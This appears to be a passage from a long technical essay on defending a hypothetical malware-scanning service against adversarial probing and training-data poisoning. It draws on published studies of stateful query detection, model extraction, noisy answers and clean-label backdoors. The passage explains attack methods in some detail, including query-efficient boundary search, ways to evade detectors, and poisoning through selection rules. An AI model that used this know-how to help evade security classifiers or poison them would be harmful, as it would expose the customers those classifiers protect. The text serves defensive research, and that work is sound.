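Antivirus products eventually detected malware in 1,474 of the flagged groups. Many of the rest contained programs that only collected information about the sandbox. Symantec later found 228 of the submitted files on customers' computers. These files had reached Anubis an average of 135 days earlier, but nobody was using the submissions as a warning.

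The submissions date from 2006 to 2013 and went to a sandbox, which reports what a file did rather than giving antivirus verdicts. Graziano and colleagues mention that others had caught known groups testing malware on VirusTotal, but they did not measure how common this was or how often malware writers ended up with an undetectable file. In one of their own cases, no antivirus product recognised the first four versions of a program, but 37 out of 50 recognised the fifth and finished version. The study is strong evidence that some malware writers test in public and leave a recognisable trail, but it does not estimate how many do. Graziano and colleagues expected malware writers to respond by moving to private testing services.

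### Detecting probing from stored queries

A service can also watch for probing as it happens by comparing each new query with earlier ones. Researchers call this stateful detection because the detector keeps a record of past queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed it in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) for an image classifier that returns only its chosen label. An attacker who can't see inside such a classifier typically submits thousands of slightly different versions of one image and uses the answers to choose the next change.

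Like some selection rules, their detector measures how similar two images are by their distance in a learned representation. For every new query, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

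They tested two attacks, one that estimates gradients from the classifier's answers and one that moves along the decision boundary:

| Attack | Average queries needed | Average times detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-estimating | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary-following | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. Each attack was detected once every 51 queries, which is about the fastest rate possible for a method that compares each query with 50 others. The researchers then tried to evade their own detector, for example by rotating or brightening each image so that successive queries looked less alike. The gradient-estimating attacks they modified this way still set off at least 100 detections on average.

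*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries across all accounts, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. The system rounds the pixel values to remove very small changes. It then slides a short window along the image, computes a hash (a scrambled number that can't easily be reversed) of the contents at each position, and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If a new image shares more than a set number of hashes with any stored image, the system rejects it.

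Small edits leave most of the fingerprint intact. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, which yield 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values each. Changing ten widely spaced values affects at most 200 windows, or 6.6%, so about 47 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes should still match. Looking up hashes is also much faster than comparing whole images. Comparing one large image with a million others took 23 minutes.

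In the 2020 version of *Blacklight*, the system detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the boundary-following attack in fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the boundary-following one. The 2019 detector flagged under 2%, as expected of a method that clears its history after each detection. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected every flagged query, compared with 78–100% success against the 2019 detector. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2019 detector, which was meant to force attackers to use many accounts, not to stop individual queries. The 2022 version of *Blacklight* extended the method to text classification.

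The designers' own tests against adaptive attackers show that evasion becomes harder but not impossible. Against a simulated attacker who could estimate gradients perfectly, Blacklight caught every attack of one type but only 81% of another. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of such detectors can catch at a given false positive rate. An operator can loosen the definition of "similar" to catch attackers who spread their queries out, but the detector will then flag more honest users.

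That trade-off is probably worse for files than for images. Both image studies assumed that honest users send unrelated pictures. One estimated false alarms from randomly ordered training images, and the other compared attack queries with randomly chosen pairs of photographs. Honest software developers, however, send successive builds of the same program. A detector that rejected any file resembling an earlier one would block many developers at their second build, but a detector that waited for 50 similar files would miss the invented attacker above, who needed only seven.

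The number of alarms is a problem too. Flagging 0.1% of the invented service's 100,000 daily files would produce about 100 alarms, more than its analysts can review in a day. To limit false alarms to four reviews a day, the service would need a false positive rate of about 0.004%. It could get closer to that rate by raising an alarm only when a group is new, its scores are falling and its sources are unusual, and by giving analysts the whole group as one case.

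Stored queries also can't be used to detect attackers who do their testing elsewhere. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their method can't detect someone who trains a substitute model, designs the altered input on it and submits that input once. A malware author with a private copy of the scanner can test files on that copy, so the first file the service receives may be the finished one.

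## What attackers learn from the system's answers

An attacker without a private copy of the classifier has to learn from what the service sends back. The verdict is only part of that. Someone who submits files to the invented file-scanning service might observe six signals:

| Signal | What it reveals | Why honest submitters care |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Which side of the blocking threshold the file is on | It is what they asked for |
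| Score | How far the file is from the threshold | It helps them judge a doubtful result |
| Notice that the service is holding the file | The score is in the review band | They know they have to wait |
| Unusual delay | The same, even without a notice | They want an answer quickly |
| Outcome of an appeal | How an analyst judges the file | It can correct a wrong verdict |
| Later change of verdict | Someone re-examined the file, or a new model scored it differently | They may already have installed it |

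Submitters can detect a review queue only when review changes an answer or how long the answer takes. If the service returns its automatic verdict immediately and analysts examine a copy afterwards, submitters see exactly what they would see without analysts.

A review queue is hard to keep internal once an analyst discovers that an allowed file is malicious. The analyst will want to block the file for everyone, and its author can notice the change by scanning it again. The service could save such findings for a weekly update, so that the date of a change reveals little about any one file, but customers would then go unprotected against known malware for an average of three and a half days longer. Few services should accept that delay. No update schedule can prevent a second leak, which occurs if analysts run a file on a machine with an internet connection. The file can contact its author's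 server, and the author learns that somebody opened it.

### Learning a classifier from its verdicts

The theory of how much a classifier's answers help an attacker goes back to Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), which is a different paper from the 2017 one of the same title by Miller, Hu and colleagues. Previous work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek's attacker knows which features the classifier might use, has one blocked example and one allowed one, and can submit any other input to see the verdict. Each change to the intended message makes it less valuable to the attacker, for instance because a reworded advertisement sells less. The attacker only needs to find an allowed message that loses little more value than necessary, which doesn't require copying the classifier.

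Lowd and Meek proved that this takes a manageable number of queries, growing as a fixed power of the size of the problem, when the classifier adds up weighted features. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can find a disguise as close as they like to the one that requires the least change. If each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict may be computationally intractable. This can make the model very hard to reconstruct, but the attacker can still evade it fairly easily with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally.

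They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker started with a message that the filter allowed and changed it step by step towards the intended spam, keeping only the changes that the filter still allowed. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median run took 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it took 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. However, 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other failed at the outset because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the verdict.

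*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a broader family of classifiers, again without requiring the attacker to map the boundary. The filters in Lowd and Meek's work never changed and never gave a wrong answer. Lowd and Meek left open whether the method would work with noisy answers, or whether knowledge of a filter would still help an attacker after the filter was retrained.

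In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who use a service's answers to build a close approximation of its model, which is called model extraction. An active learner does much the same with an analyst's labels. The paper shows that any active-learning method that invents its own inputs can serve as an extraction attack with the same number of queries. Research that lets models learn from fewer labels can therefore help attackers copy a model with fewer queries.

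Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what type of model the service uses, can submit any combination of feature values and sees only the verdict. For a linear classifier with 64 features, they needed 900 verdicts to recover the direction of the boundary with an error of at most 0.0001. At Amazon's price for online predictions, that came to nine cents. If the service had also returned its confidence scores, 65 answers would have been enough for a comparable model, because each score gives the attacker an equation to use in solving for the weights. Copying decision trees took from 361 to about 255,000 verdicts.

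These figures probably overstate how well a malware author would do, because the researchers submitted lists of numbers and, like Grosse and colleagues, didn't have to build real files to match. They also didn't extract deep neural networks, which they consider much harder to analyse. They note that a small error in the boundary's direction is often a poor measure of how many verdicts the copy gets wrong.

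### Ten answers along one line

The leak is easier to measure along a single line between a blocked input and an allowed one. If an attacker can produce 1,023 intermediate versions, each slightly less suspicious than the last, the verdict could change at any of 1,024 places. Testing the middle version rules out half of those places, and each further test at the middle of what remains rules out half again, so ten verdicts narrow the boundary to one place in 1,024.

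Files rarely allow such fine steps, so the attacker often needs fewer answers. The earlier example had seven versions of one program, with scores falling from 0.95 to 0.025. An attacker who prepared all seven in advance, and knew that the service blocked the first and allowed the last, could find the boundary by submitting the versions that score 0.41, 0.07 and 0.19, in that order. Because those scores don't fall steadily, a service that looks only for falling scores would miss this search. It should also look for near-copies whose scores close in on the threshold from both sides.

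Attackers learn more if the service publishes the score. In that example each edit divides the odds by the same amount, so an attacker can predict every score on the line from two of them. The attacker still has to find the service's threshold score, but only once, because it is the same for every file. Reporting "low", "medium" or "high" risk hides the exact score but gives the attacker two boundaries to find.

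A visible "held" outcome has the same effect. If the service announces a hold for every file in the review band, an attacker can locate both edges of the band to one part in 1,000 with at most 20 answers, ten for each edge. No method can guarantee this with fewer than 12, because there are about 525,000 ways to place the two edges and each answer has three possible values.

Revealing the lower edge of the band does more damage than revealing the upper edge. In the earlier example, the attacker couldn't learn from verdicts alone that a sixth edit would take the file out of the band. With hold notices, the attacker could learn this, and analysts would see fewer altered files as attackers learned to make one more edit.

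The service leaks much less information if it holds only the 80 files that analysts will review. If these are chosen at random from the band, each file there has an 8% chance of being held. A hold still proves that a file is in the band, but a single submission that isn't held is only weak evidence that it is outside. An attacker would need 36 submissions at the same score, none of them held, to be 95% sure that the score was outside the band.

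The selection rule also affects how much the system leaks. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied a labeller who sometimes declines to answer. If the labeller declines more often the closer an input is to the boundary, a learner can find the boundary just by comparing refusal rates at different points. If the rate is the same everywhere, the refusals don't help. Random selection holds inputs at a constant rate inside the band, while uncertainty sampling concentrates the holds around p = 0.5, which helps an attacker locate the boundary.

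Yan and colleagues studied honest learners, and their result matters most when answers near the boundary are unreliable. Under one set of assumptions, with an error of one part in 1,000, using the refusals cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A service that adds noise to its verdicts but leaves its holds visible could therefore lose much of the noise's benefit.

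### Slower answers and fewer of them

Delaying every answer by a day stretches ten sequential answers to ten days. But the attacker can submit several versions at once. As *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning* describes for ordinary as well as quantum search, k simultaneous questions can divide a range into k + 1 parts. To reach one part in 1,024, the attacker can trade days for files:

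| Files per day | Days | Files in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The delay does help, because 31 near-copies in one day would be a larger group than any in an ordinary day's band and so easier to notice. But it also makes the senders of 99,000 harmless files wait a day. That would ruin a service that scans downloads, though a marketplace that vets new apps before listing them might tolerate the wait.

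Delaying only the doubtful files makes fewer customers wait, but it shows attackers which files were held. To make delays uninformative, the service has to delay files outside the band just as often as those inside it. Analysts review 8% of the band, so the service would also have to delay 8% of the other 99,000 files, or 7,920 a day, purely as disguise. Alternatively, it could conceal the 80 daily reviews by releasing every answer exactly four hours after submission, but then every customer would have to wait that long.

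Rate limits do little against a search along one line. With a limit of five files a day per account and immediate answers, one account can finish in two days. Delaying answers by a day raises that to four days, because each day's five files divide the remaining range into six parts, and four rounds narrow it to 1/1,296 of its original width. An attacker with seven accounts can submit 31 files a day and finish in two days again, even with the delay.

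The same limit is a serious obstacle to learning a whole model. At five answers a day, the 900 verdicts in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment would take 180 days, and a service that retrains weekly would replace its model about 25 times in that period. Lowd and Meek's 10,000 queries would take more than five years. An attacker with 100 accounts, however, would need only two days for the first and 20 days for the second.

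So the limit works only if the service can recognise accounts that belong together, for instance by a shared payment card, device or signing certificate, and count them as one. With linking, the attacker with seven accounts again needs four days. Linking requires the service to collect and keep more information about everyone, and it will sometimes link strangers, such as staff who share a network address. The service can reduce this harm by letting people who reach the limit confirm a phone number or provide other proof of identity, which is a small nuisance for one person but expensive for someone running hundreds of accounts.

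### Wrong answers on purpose

A service could also flip some of its answers at random. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, analyse searches in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p. A correct yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a noisy one carries 1 − H(p), where H is the entropy formula used earlier for uncertainty sampling, with logarithms to base 2. When p is 0.1, that is 0.53 bits, so ten bits take about 10/0.53, or 19 answers. The table applies the same calculation to other rates, alongside the number of harmless files that would get a flipped answer:

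| Answers flipped | Minimum answers, roughly | Harmless files affected a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 11 | 990 |
| 10% | 19 | 9,900 |
| 25% | 53 | 24,750 |
| 40% | 344 | 39,600 |

Flipping 10% of answers hurts the defender far more than the attacker. The attacker needs nine more submissions, while the flips affect 20 times as many harmless files a day as the classifier would wrongly flag at a 0.5% false positive rate. They would also release a tenth of the malware that the classifier had caught.

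A security service would presumably flip answers only from "allowed" to "blocked". This protects customers but weakens the noise, because the attacker can trust every "allowed". *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) relates the number of answers needed in such one-sided cases to the capacity of an asymmetric communication channel. Flipping 10% of "allowed" answers leaves a capacity of 0.76 bits per answer, so the attacker needs only about 13 answers. Nearly all of the roughly 9,900 honest submitters a day would still suffer.

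These are minimums, and a real search needs more answers to be reliable. If 10% of answers are flipped in each direction, a search that is right 95% of the time needs about 21 answers, based on the leading terms of a bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). That figure is rough because the bound is meant for very large ranges. Even an attacker who simply submits each version seven times and accepts the majority answer would finish in 70 answers and be right about 97% of the time. The service could prevent this by always repeating its first answer to the same file, but an attacker can make trivially different copies.

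Chandrasekaran and colleagues found much the same in experiments with whole models. With 40% of answers flipped, extracting the 64-feature classifier took 36,546 queries instead of 900, at a cost of $3.65. They also proved that an attacker can overcome random flipping by repeating queries, with a moderate increase in their number, as long as each answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

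Noise concentrated near the boundary did better. In one tested defence, the service answers each query with a slightly different model drawn from a family of accurate ones. Clear cases get the same verdict every time, while those near the boundary get a nearly random one. Efficient extraction methods mostly query inputs near the boundary, and the ones tested against this defence failed. A slower method that averaged the answers to random inputs still worked, using at most 10,000 queries for a rough copy and about ten million for a precise one.

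For the invented service, randomising verdicts only inside the review band would affect about 1,000 files a day instead of 100,000. But an attacker can respond by editing files until they fall outside the band. In the earlier example, going from the threshold to the band's lower edge takes about one extra edit. Analysts had at least a small chance of seeing altered files inside the band, and the noise would drive those files out of it.

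### Answering normally and watching

A service can instead answer as usual, record the pattern and act later. This doesn't raise the ten-answer figure, but the attacker gets no sign of having been noticed and keeps submitting related files, which analysts can use to find others.

*The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* summarises a model from Stein, Chen and Mangla's paper on Facebook's protective system. An attack runs freely until the company detects it and prepares a response. The response then works until the attackers notice it and change their method. Attackers control the first half of this cycle and defenders control the second. A response that is harder to notice should therefore stay effective for longer.

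Waiting harms no one while the attacker is testing files that nobody else receives. Once another customer gets a related file, waiting leaves that customer exposed to keep a secret, so the service should block the file. Some services might go further and tell a suspected prober that a file is "allowed" while blocking it for everyone else. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest person will install malware because the service said it was safe. A service that sells verdicts shouldn't do this, although a social network can hide a suspected spammer's posts from other people with less risk.

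### Reasons and appeals

Honest users need to know why the service blocked something, but the same reasons are useful to attackers. Suppose one of 64 features is pushing a file over the threshold. An attacker could find it with six verdicts, each ruling out half of the remaining candidates. A message that names the feature reveals as much as all six verdicts, while a reason chosen from four broad categories reveals at most as much as two. Broad categories are therefore a sensible compromise for automatic messages, if they still let an honest developer work out what to fix. Where a law or contract entitles someone to a fuller explanation, a person can give it after checking who is asking.

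Czajka (2012), in *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder*, announced that Google's Gmail would show a short explanation above every message in the spam folder, partly to teach people about scams. Spammers can also see these explanations if they send messages to their own accounts, and Lowd and Meek's attacker worked by sending messages to a test account. The announcement shows that a very large operator accepted this risk, but it isn't evidence that spammers made no use of the explanations.

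Senders get vaguer information. Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* gives general reasons, such as words that look like spam or a sender's history of sending it, and directs senders to a tool with figures on their spam rates and reputation. Gmail also runs a feedback programme for companies that send bulk email for others. According to emailexpert, a trade publication, the programme doesn't report every complaint, and a Gmail representative expected spammers to get into it eventually. Totals help an honest company that sends thousands of messages see that something is wrong with a campaign, but they don't give a spammer a verdict on each variant. They are less useful to someone who sends ten emails a day and finds that one has disappeared.

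An attacker can learn from an appeal whether a disguise fools an analyst, which no automatic answer would reveal. But an appeal also raises the file's chance of human review from 8% to 100%. Few attackers would want that for a file they hope to use, so appeals leak less than they might seem to.

The larger problem with appeals is the workload. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the service wrongly flags 495 harmless files a day. If a fifth of the senders appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the appeals would take about 25 hours of staff time a day, more than the whole team has. The service could settle simple appeals by checking the publisher's certificate, or let senders vouch for files that only they will receive. If it discourages appeals instead, analysts lose their best source of information about wrong verdicts, and small developers with no contact at the company bear most of the harm.

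### When secrecy protects little

All of these measures depend on the attacker having to query the service. Someone with a private copy of the scanner can get unlimited verdicts without delay or monitoring, and public scanning sites often include the same products. Attackers may not need the real classifier either, because inputs designed to fool one model often fool another, as in Rawat and colleagues' experiments.

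*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of the reported success of model extraction attacks to data that the attackers already had. Published attacks report copying complex models with one or two thousand queries, but research on active learning gets less impressive results in the same settings. An attacker who already has a large collection of labelled malware may therefore gain little from the service's answers, and hiding them would hardly matter. An attacker with no such data would depend on the answers much more, but would be less dangerous than the published attacks suggest.

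It is also unclear how many real attackers search efficiently. The studies with query counts describe simulated attackers, and the malware developers in Graziano and colleagues' sandbox records seem to have made a few changes, looked at the result and tried again. The ten-answer figure measures how much the service reveals, and real attackers may not use all of it.

Secrecy protects a classifier more when the classifier depends on information that an attacker can't reproduce. Google says the signals Gmail's filters use include the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and user reports. A spammer can test a message's wording on a private filter, but can't use that filter to learn how thousands of recipients will react. Unlike Lowd and Meek's attacker, the spammer also can't freely choose the values of these signals.

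Vendors have little reason to withhold explanations in a scanner that customers install on their own computers, because an attacker can get most of the same information in private. An operator that keeps its model and much of its data on its own servers has more to protect. It should start by hiding exact scores and holds, which honest users can mostly do without, and by limiting the number of answers per linked group of accounts. Long delays and deliberate errors harm honest users far more for each extra answer they force an attacker to collect.

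## Retraining on reviewed inputs and guarding against poisoned data

Saul and colleagues write that the most common response to concept drift in malware detection is to have experts label new samples and retrain the classifier on them. The invented service receives 700,000 files a week, and its analysts label 560 of them. If the service also trains on the rest, it has to label them automatically, using verdicts from other companies' antivirus products or from its own classifier. The analysts' 560 labels will then barely change the next model unless training gives them extra weight. That extra weight also gives more influence over the model to an attacker who can get files sent to the analysts.

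### Weighting a few labels against many

Training adjusts the model to minimize its total penalty for wrong answers. A weight multiplies the penalty for one file, so a labeled file with a weight of 10 counts as much as ten copies with a weight of 1.

Suppose 20 malicious files look identical to the model. An automatic labeler wrongly marks 19 of them as harmless, but an analyst examines the 20th and correctly marks it as malicious. With the common logarithmic penalty, the total penalty for the group is −w log p − 19 log(1 − p), where w is the weight of the analyst's label relative to an automatic label and p is the probability of being malicious that the model gives each file. The total is smallest when p = w/(w + 19). If the analyst instead wrongly marks the 20th file as harmless and the automatic labeler correctly marks the other 19 as malicious, the total is smallest when p = 19/(w + 19).

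| Weight of the analyst's label | p if only the analyst is right | p if only the analyst is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 900 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The service blocks files that score above 0.09. If the analyst's correct label has a weight of 1, the next model still allows all 20 files, but with a weight of 10, the model blocks them all. With a weight of 900, one wrong label from a fooled analyst can outweigh 19 correct labels and make the model allow the whole group.

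The right weight depends on how many other files there are. In the VirusTotal experiment, Miller and colleagues gave ten times the usual weight to files that the reviewer had called harmless. Only about 1,200 files arrived each day, so if all 80 daily labels had received that weight, they would have made up 42% of the day's total weight. At the invented service they would make up 0.8%. Reaching 42% there would take a weight of about 900, which the table shows to be dangerous. Engineers should try several weights and compare the resulting models on later files.

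Automatic labels can also teach the model to repeat its mistakes. Under the earlier assumption, the service confidently allows 140 altered malicious files a day. If software labels every allowed file harmless, the next model trains on 980 of these a week, while analysts review only about 34 altered files from the band. This can happen even if the attackers didn't intend to affect training. *ADAPT* (2025), which retrains malware detectors on labels that software assigns, warns that planted files can make such a system reinforce its own wrong predictions, and describes defence against targeted poisoning as an open challenge. A service can reduce the problem by keeping newly allowed files out of training for a month and then checking other companies' verdicts on them, but the model will learn more slowly about new harmless software.

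### What one label can fix

When an analyst finds an altered malicious file, the service can immediately block exact copies by their fingerprint. Retraining the classifier may also help it detect related files, depending on which features they share with the altered one.

Suppose an analyst labels a file as malware. Every file in its family loads an unusual code library, and the author has added text from popular harmless programs as a disguise. Training on the new label raises the weights of both the library and the text. Thousands of harmless files contain the same text, so their labels keep the text's weight low, and most of the increase goes to the library. The next model can then use the library to catch other files in the family. If a labelled file's only distinctive feature is its exact size, the model may learn to recognise only that file. If no feature separates the file from harmless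 software, the model can't learn to block it without also blocking harmless files.

Li, Akil and Bertino examined whether training on altered malware protects a detector that engineers also update for concept drift, in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026). Their detector converts each Windows program into an image and learns features that look alike in old and new files, so plentiful old labels remain useful when new ones are scarce. The researchers trained it on malware from March to May 2024. For each month from July to November, they updated it with 500 randomly chosen, labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

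They considered two attackers. The white-box attacker knew everything about the model and changed the image's pixel values slightly, by up to 2 steps out of 255 in a weak version and 8 in a strong one. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's score and rewrote the program in ways that kept it working. To defend the detector, the researchers ran these attacks themselves and trained it on the results. An attack succeeded if it made the detector allow a malicious file that it had previously caught. The table averages results over the five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%:

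| Altered files used in training | Strong pixel attack succeeds | Program rewriting succeeds | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak pixel attack on old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Strong pixel attack on old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten new programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
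| Rewritten old and new programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training helped mainly against the kind and strength of attack it had covered. Training on the weak pixel attack cut that attack's success rate from 100% to 3.2%, but the strong version still succeeded three times out of four. Detectors trained on rewritten programs had no protection against pixel changes. Training on rewritten versions of only the new programs protected against rewriting with little downside. Adding rewritten versions of the old programs gave little more protection and reduced the detector's ability to catch ordinary malware by over half.

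The pixel attack is a worst case, because the researchers changed the images without building programs that would produce them. They also measured success only on malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, which left as few as 54 files in one month at the strictest setting. The rewriting attack's success against the undefended detector varied by ±8.8 points between months, so the differences between the first three rows in that column mean little. The same attack beat another published detector more than 90% of the time, so 12.9% isn't typical of malware detectors.

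Li and colleagues trained their model on attacks against every program in the training set that they could alter, which gives a model far more to learn from than one altered file from the review queue. That file is probably most useful for showing engineers which kind of alteration is in use, so that they can make more examples of it. The researchers suggest running two detectors, each trained against a different kind of attack, and flagging a file if either detector flags it. If each wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, the invented service could get up to 990 false alarms a day, instead of 495 with one detector.

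### How the selection rule lets outsiders into training

Suppose an outsider submits 100 files a day to the invented service, and analysts review 80 files a day. If the analysts picked at random from the whole intake, they would review one of the outsider's files about every 12 days. If they picked at random from the review band, and all 100 of the outsider's files scored there, they would review about seven of them a day, or 9% of the new labels. If they picked the files nearest the boundary, and the outsider's were nearest, all 80 labels would be for the outsider's files. Uncertainty sampling can therefore make one submitter's share of the labels about a thousand times larger than random sampling from the whole intake would.

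Even if the analysts label every one of those files correctly, retraining on them can harm the model, because unrepresentative files can move the decision boundary in the wrong direction for ordinary files.

Miller, Hu and colleagues at Pennsylvania State measured this effect in 2017 with a linear classifier. They began with artificial data that had two features and two classes. The classes formed round clouds of points centred two units either side of a vertical line, which was the best possible boundary. The classifier started with five labelled points from each class. It then selected one point at a time from 190 unlabelled ones, received the point's label and retrained.

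The simulated attacker knew all the data and the classifier's current decision boundary, and added one point to the unlabelled pool in each round. Every added point lay exactly on the boundary, so uncertainty sampling always chose it. The attacker picked the candidate on the boundary whose label should improve the classifier least. The simulated labeller always gave the label that the best possible boundary would give.

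The researchers compared uncertainty sampling with random selection and with a rule called maximum expected utility. Like the retraining rule that Minnei and colleagues tested, maximum expected utility tries both possible labels for each point and picks the point whose label should help most on average.

Over ten runs, the attack made strict uncertainty sampling less accurate for the first 15 labels, even though every label was correct. In a separate single run, the classifier's boundary had clearly tilted after nine labels. The damage didn't last, and once the boundary was close to the best one, correctly labelled points on it may even have helped to refine it.

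The attack barely affected maximum expected utility, whose error fell fastest at the start. But with or without an attacker, it chose many of its points from one class, which gave the classifier a biased sample, and the classifier settled on a worse boundary in the long run.

The second test used images of handwritten 5s and 6s, with 784 pixels as features. The attack delayed learning much more than in the first test, and uncertainty sampling went from the best rule without an attack to the worst with one. Some of the attacker's images were blends of a 5 and a 6, labelled by a classifier that the researchers had trained on the whole collection. The correct label for such a blend is hard to define, and few files or payments are a similar mix of malicious and legitimate.

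In both tests the correct boundary did not change, so the classifier could eventually learn it. Concept drift keeps changing a malware detector's correct boundary, so an attacker who can only delay learning could do so after every change. The experiments did not include drift, so they can't show how much these repeated delays would matter.

### Mixing the selection rules

Miller, Hu and colleagues address this problem by choosing the rule at random for each label. The system uses maximum expected utility with probability q and uncertainty sampling otherwise. They keep some uncertainty sampling because it corrects maximum expected utility's preference for one class and is good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet.

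The experiments used q values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Under attack, accuracy improved as q rose, and at 0.75 the error on the digits fell quickly and steadily. Without an attack, all three mixtures did about equally well. Random selection also resisted the attack, but with no attacker the classifier learned the digits poorly from it.

The test gave the mixture an advantage, because the attacker targeted only uncertainty sampling and maximum expected utility favours exactly the points that this attacker avoided. An attacker who knew about the mixture could look for inputs that both rules would choose. Maximum expected utility is also slow. The invented service would have to retrain its classifier 2,000 times to rank the 1,000 files in its band once.

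Random selection from the band is a practical substitute. Suppose the service picks 20 of its daily 80 files by uncertainty and 60 at random. The outsider's 100 files would fill the first 20 places and about four of the other 60, taking 30% of the labels instead of all of them. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) also suggest randomising or combining selection rules in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. In one of their tests on photographs, an attack succeeded about 16% of the time when the system chose images at random, and 44–48% with two versions of uncertainty sampling.

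### When every label is correct

Zhi and colleagues tested attacks that aim to create a backdoor, a weakness that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a particular mark. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. In a clean-label attack, the planted training examples belong to the class that annotators give them, so careful labelling doesn't stop the attack.

In the 2021 Double-Cross experiments, three annotators labeled each image, and 98.1% of the crafted images received the label the attacker wanted. In August 2025, Zhi and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 94% with simulated annotators that always gave the correct label.

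Both results come from image classifiers. An image can change slightly and still show the same thing, but an altered program has to keep working and a fraudster's payment has to go through. Malware analysts can also run a file or read its code, while the annotators only looked at pictures. Neither experiment shows how often an attacker could get a useful file or payment past those checks. The 94% also depended on access to the model itself. When Zhi and colleagues gave the attacker only a different model, the advantage over random selection disappeared.

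In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot planted harmless, correctly labelled files that all carried the same alteration in a malware classifier's training data, then altered malware in the same way. On Android apps, a small alteration got 71–72% of malware past the classifier without any planted files and about 87% with 4,000 of them. On Windows files, 1,000 planted files changed a small alteration's success rate by between −5 and +8 percentage points. With large alterations, more than 90% of the malware got through even without poisoning, so planted files could add little.

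Analysts in this scenario also checked the 500 files that looked most unfamiliar. When those checks are counted, planting more files sometimes made the whole attack less successful. Some of the systems that picked the unfamiliar files had to learn to tell the planted ones apart, which moved everything with the alteration further from ordinary harmless files and made analysts more likely to see the malware. This is a reason to include distance in a mixed selection rule. However, 500 files were 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps in the month tested, while the invented service's analysts see 0.08% of its intake. Yang and colleagues also made every file added at retraining a planted one, which gives the attacker more influence than most would have.

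### Limiting sources and checking labels

None of these experiments tested a limit on how many labels can come from one source, but the share an attacker could supply under such a limit is easy to calculate. If the service accepts at most four training labels a day from each linked group of accounts, one group can supply 5% of the day's 80. An attacker with seven groups that the service fails to link to each other can supply 35%, and one with 20 such groups can supply all 80.

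The limit should apply only to training. If a source looks suspicious, analysts may need to review 40 of its files, but only four of the verdicts need to enter the training data. Like limits on reviewing, this puts large publishers at a disadvantage, because the classifier will learn from only four of their files a day unless the service allows more from publishers whose identity it has checked.

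How much those shares matter depends on the weight given to analysts' labels. Miller, Hu and colleagues describe an attack in which Huang and colleagues used contrived spam full of ordinary words to train a spam filter to block ordinary mail. The attack caused very high false positive rates when the contrived messages were only 5% of the training data. At a weight of 10, all 80 of the invented service's labels carry 0.8% of the day's total weight, and four carry 0.04%. At a weight of 900, ten labels would carry 5%.

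Backdoors need less poisoned data. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that planted examples making up 0.1% of a network-traffic classifier's training data created a backdoor that worked about half the time. For malware, 0.5% created one that worked a quarter of the time. Limiting how many examples each source can contribute makes such an attack harder but can't rule it out.

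A second review can catch an analyst's mistakes. If two analysts each miss 10% of malicious files independently, both will miss only 1% of them. But a second review adds nothing if a disguise fools everyone who hasn't seen it before, so the second analyst should use different evidence, such as the file's behaviour in a sandbox if the first read its code. Rechecking can't help against a clean-label attack because the labels are already correct. Since the team doesn't have time to review everything twice, it should recheck "harmless" verdicts on files from new sources or large groups, where a mistake would change the model most. If the analysts disagree, the service can keep the file out of training.

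### Quarantine and the loss of novelty

A service can also hold new training files until software has looked for suspicious groups among them. Severi and colleagues tested a method that does this in four steps:

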